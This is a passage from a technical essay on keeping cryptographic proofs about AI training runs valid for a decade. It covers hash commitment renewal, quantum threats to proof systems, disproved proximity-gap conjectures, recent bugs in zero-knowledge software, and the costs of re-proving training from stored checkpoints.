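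A company can renew its commitments before SHA-256 collisions become practical. Around 2030, for example, it could hash the original files with a newer function and log the new hash beside the old one. A file presented in 2036 would then have to match both. Hashing only the old hash isn't enough, because two files with the same SHA-256 hash would also have the same new hash.

Some proof designs also depend on younger hash functions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hash the intermediate results of training with Poseidon, which takes far less computation inside a proof than SHA-256. They treat Poseidon as replaceable, but a trainer can't replace it in a chain of hashes it has already published. It would be safer to log a SHA-256 hash of the underlying files as well, at least for the checkpoints the trainer keeps.

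### Proofs that lose soundness but keep secrets

By 2036, a proof from 2026 could become forgeable or start to reveal the data and weights. Either failure can happen without the other.

| Proof family | Soundness depends on | Against a quantum computer | Typical proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves with a secret setup, such as Groth16 | The hardness of elliptic-curve problems, and nobody having kept the setup secret | Becomes forgeable | Under a kilobyte |
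| Elliptic curves without a secret setup, such as Bulletproofs | The hardness of elliptic-curve problems | Becomes forgeable | A few kilobytes |
| Hash-based proofs, such as STARKs | A hash function and the properties of error-correcting codes | Expected to hold | Hundreds of kilobytes |

Some systems shrink a hash-based proof by wrapping it in an elliptic-curve proof. The company should archive the inner proof too, because anyone who breaks the curve could forge the wrapper.

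Groth16 has perfect zero knowledge. Someone who knows only the public statement and the setup secret can generate simulated proofs with exactly the same probabilities as real ones:

$$\Pr[\text{real proof} = \pi] = \Pr[\text{simulated proof} = \pi] \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

A simulated proof can't contain information about the weights, because its maker never had them. A real proof follows the same distribution, so it can't contain any either, and no future computer can extract any from it. If a quantum computer arrives in 2034, anyone with access to it will be able to forge Groth16 proofs, but proofs made in 2026 still won't reveal the weights.

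A Pedersen commitment $C$ hides the company's value even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, because every possible value $m'$ has an $r'$ that gives the same $C$. For the same reason, a company that can compute $r'$ can falsely claim that it committed to $m'$. No commitment can both hide its contents from an unlimited attacker and bind an unlimited prover.

An encrypted file, by contrast, does contain the secret, and only the difficulty of decryption protects it. An attacker can copy the file in 2026 and wait until decryption becomes possible. For example, the key service in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design encrypts the key to the weights with a temporary public key before sending it. If the public key uses elliptic curves, anyone who recorded the message and copied the encrypted weights could later decrypt both with a quantum computer. Revoking keys in 2034 wouldn't protect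 copies made in 2026. Ten-year-old weights may have little commercial value, but patients' records of the same age will still be sensitive.

### Weaker mathematics than designers assumed

Hash-based proofs are the natural choice for evidence that has to last, but in 2025 researchers found that many of them relied on a false conjecture.

These proofs encode the prover's data with an error-correcting code, whose redundancy makes a false computation show up in many places. The verifier opens some of these places at random. If an error affects a fraction $\delta$ of the places, $t$ openings all miss it with probability $(1-\delta)^t$. A larger $\delta$ means fewer openings and a shorter proof, so designers want to assume the largest safe value. For a code that doubles the length of the data, established mathematics supports a $\delta$ of about $1-\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.29. The "proximity gaps" conjecture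 allowed values up to almost 0.5. Reducing the chance of a miss to $2^{-100}$ takes about 200 openings with the smaller value and about 100 with the larger one.

Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved several versions of the conjecture that extended to this upper limit. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, also found that some of the assumed values were unsafe. Much of the range between the proven and the disproved values remains open, as zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* explains.

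The practical loss of security is limited. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, a post for the Ethereum Foundation, Kadianakis (2025) wrote that a system advertised with 100 bits of security might have only 80. A forger would then need about $2^{80}$ attempts, or $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, instead of $2^{100}$. Each attempt takes many operations, so forging a proof would still take a lot of computation, but a company that trains models with more than $10^{25}$ operations has far more computing power than most forgers.

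The company can avoid this risk by using only proven values. According to zkSecurity, this roughly doubles the size of the proof and the time to check it, but has little effect on the time to make it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their combined proof to be about 200 kilobytes, so doubling it would hardly matter. The Ethereum Foundation set the end of 2026 as its deadline for proof systems to reach 128 bits of provable security.

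Later research may recover some of the lost efficiency. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the remaining questions. *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius* (Jo, 2026) proves that values slightly beyond the old limit are safe in one number system. Evidence meant to last ten years shouldn't depend on the answers to the open questions.

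A second result from 2025 concerned the Fiat-Shamir transformation, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes of the prover's messages. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that in some sumcheck-based systems, a prover that chooses the program can exploit this by writing one that computes the same hash internally. The prover can then prepare for the challenges and prove a false output. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect practical attacks, because the programs are highly contrived. For a training claim, the verifier can reduce the risk further by reviewing the program or supplying it.

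### Bugs in proof software

Ordinary programming mistakes look like a more immediate danger. A proof circuit is a list of equations, called constraints, that the secret values must satisfy. The Orchard circuit was missing a constraint, so an attacker could put false inputs into a multiplication and still pass the check. Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a day after the model's release.

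Researchers reported other serious bugs in the same year. These three affected zero-knowledge virtual machines, the kind of software that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use to check training steps:

- **OpenVM:** Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a bug that their AI auditor found in a library for elliptic-curve pairings (an operation that many signatures and proofs use). A dishonest prover could make any false pairing equation pass. The proving system itself was sound, so the bug affected only programs that used the library.
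- **Miden:** Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, reports an unchecked input that would have let a dishonest prover forge Falcon signatures and steal funds. Falcon is a post-quantum signature, but resistance to quantum computers is no help when the surrounding code skips a check.
- **SP1:** Releases 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 had a flaw in one of the programs that check proofs, according to EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026). A proof could declare dimensions for its data that didn't match the data it contained, and the checker might then accept an invalid computation.

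AI helped to find at least three of these four bugs, counting Miden, where AI agents built the auditors' tools. By 2036 much better auditors will have examined the proof software of 2026, and the company should expect them to find bugs. Its own system may be especially vulnerable because the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues needs eight specialised circuits. One of these, for the GPU's multiplication and rounding, contains over 99% of the constraints, and a missing constraint there could let a trainer pass off false arithmetic as correct.

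Machine-checked proofs can rule out many such mistakes. Dahlgren's team wrote 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness covering a large part of Miden's core library. zkSecurity produced machine-checked proofs that Orchard's main circuit and all its components are sound and complete. The Orchard work required a specialist team and dealt with a fixed circuit. A new system for training would need the same kind of verification before anyone relied on it for ten years.

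If a bug was only in the checking program, as with SP1, the court can run a repaired checker on the archived proof. The repaired checker should accept an honest proof and reject one that exploited the flaw. If the bug was in the circuit itself, a forged proof may look exactly like an honest one, so the company has to prove the steps again.

### Proving the run again

A company that kept its checkpoints and data can make a new proof in 2036 with a proof system that nobody has broken. The new proof has to match the hashes that the company logged in 2026, so the company can't invent a different training history. The old proof system no longer matters, but the hash function must still be secure, or the company must have renewed the commitment before the function weakened.

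Zcash is in a harder position than the training company, which has all the secret inputs, provided it didn't delete them. The secrets behind Zcash's transactions belong to many separate users. Wilcox and colleagues propose moving everyone's coins to a new pool and counting them as they leave the old one.

To repeat a training step, the trainer needs more than the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list what else to keep, including the optimizer state, the position in the dataset, the random seeds, the numerical precision, and the order in which the GPUs added numbers. For their example model, which has 405 billion parameters, a checkpoint with the optimizer state would take about 5 terabytes at a typical 12 bytes per parameter.

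The company can save storage by keeping fewer checkpoints, but it then has to rerun more steps to reach the one in dispute. Assume 100,000 steps at $1,000 each:

| Checkpoint kept every | Storage | Average rerun to reach a random step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | About 5 petabytes | About 50 steps, or $50,000 |
| 1,000 steps | About 500 terabytes | About 500 steps, or $500,000 |
| 10,000 steps | About 50 terabytes | About 5,000 steps, or $5 million |

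These costs come on top of the proof itself, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put at $14,000 for a full step. Computation will probably be cheaper in 2036, but the chips will be different. The rerun has to reproduce the rounding of a 2026 GPU exactly, so the company would have to keep some old servers running or simulate them in software, which is very slow. The researchers still list making the proof circuits work across different kinds of GPU as an open problem.

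Nobody can attest again in 2036 to what a server did in 2026. The company could rerun the disputed steps inside a newer TEE, which would sign a statement that the results match the logged hashes. That would support the claim that M came from the licensed data, but it wouldn't replace lost evidence about the machines used in 2026, such as how much computing they did or whether they also trained another model.

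Keeping everything for ten years may also conflict with the company's other obligations. A licence might require it to delete the books once training ends, and a hospital might demand the same for patients' records. Without the original batches, the company can no longer prove or replay the steps that used them, and has to rely on whatever proofs and reports it made in 2026. Before it deletes the data, it could have an independent auditor replay a random sample of those steps and log the signed result. It could also prove some of them with a second, unrelated proof system, so a single flaw wouldn't discredit all the evidence.
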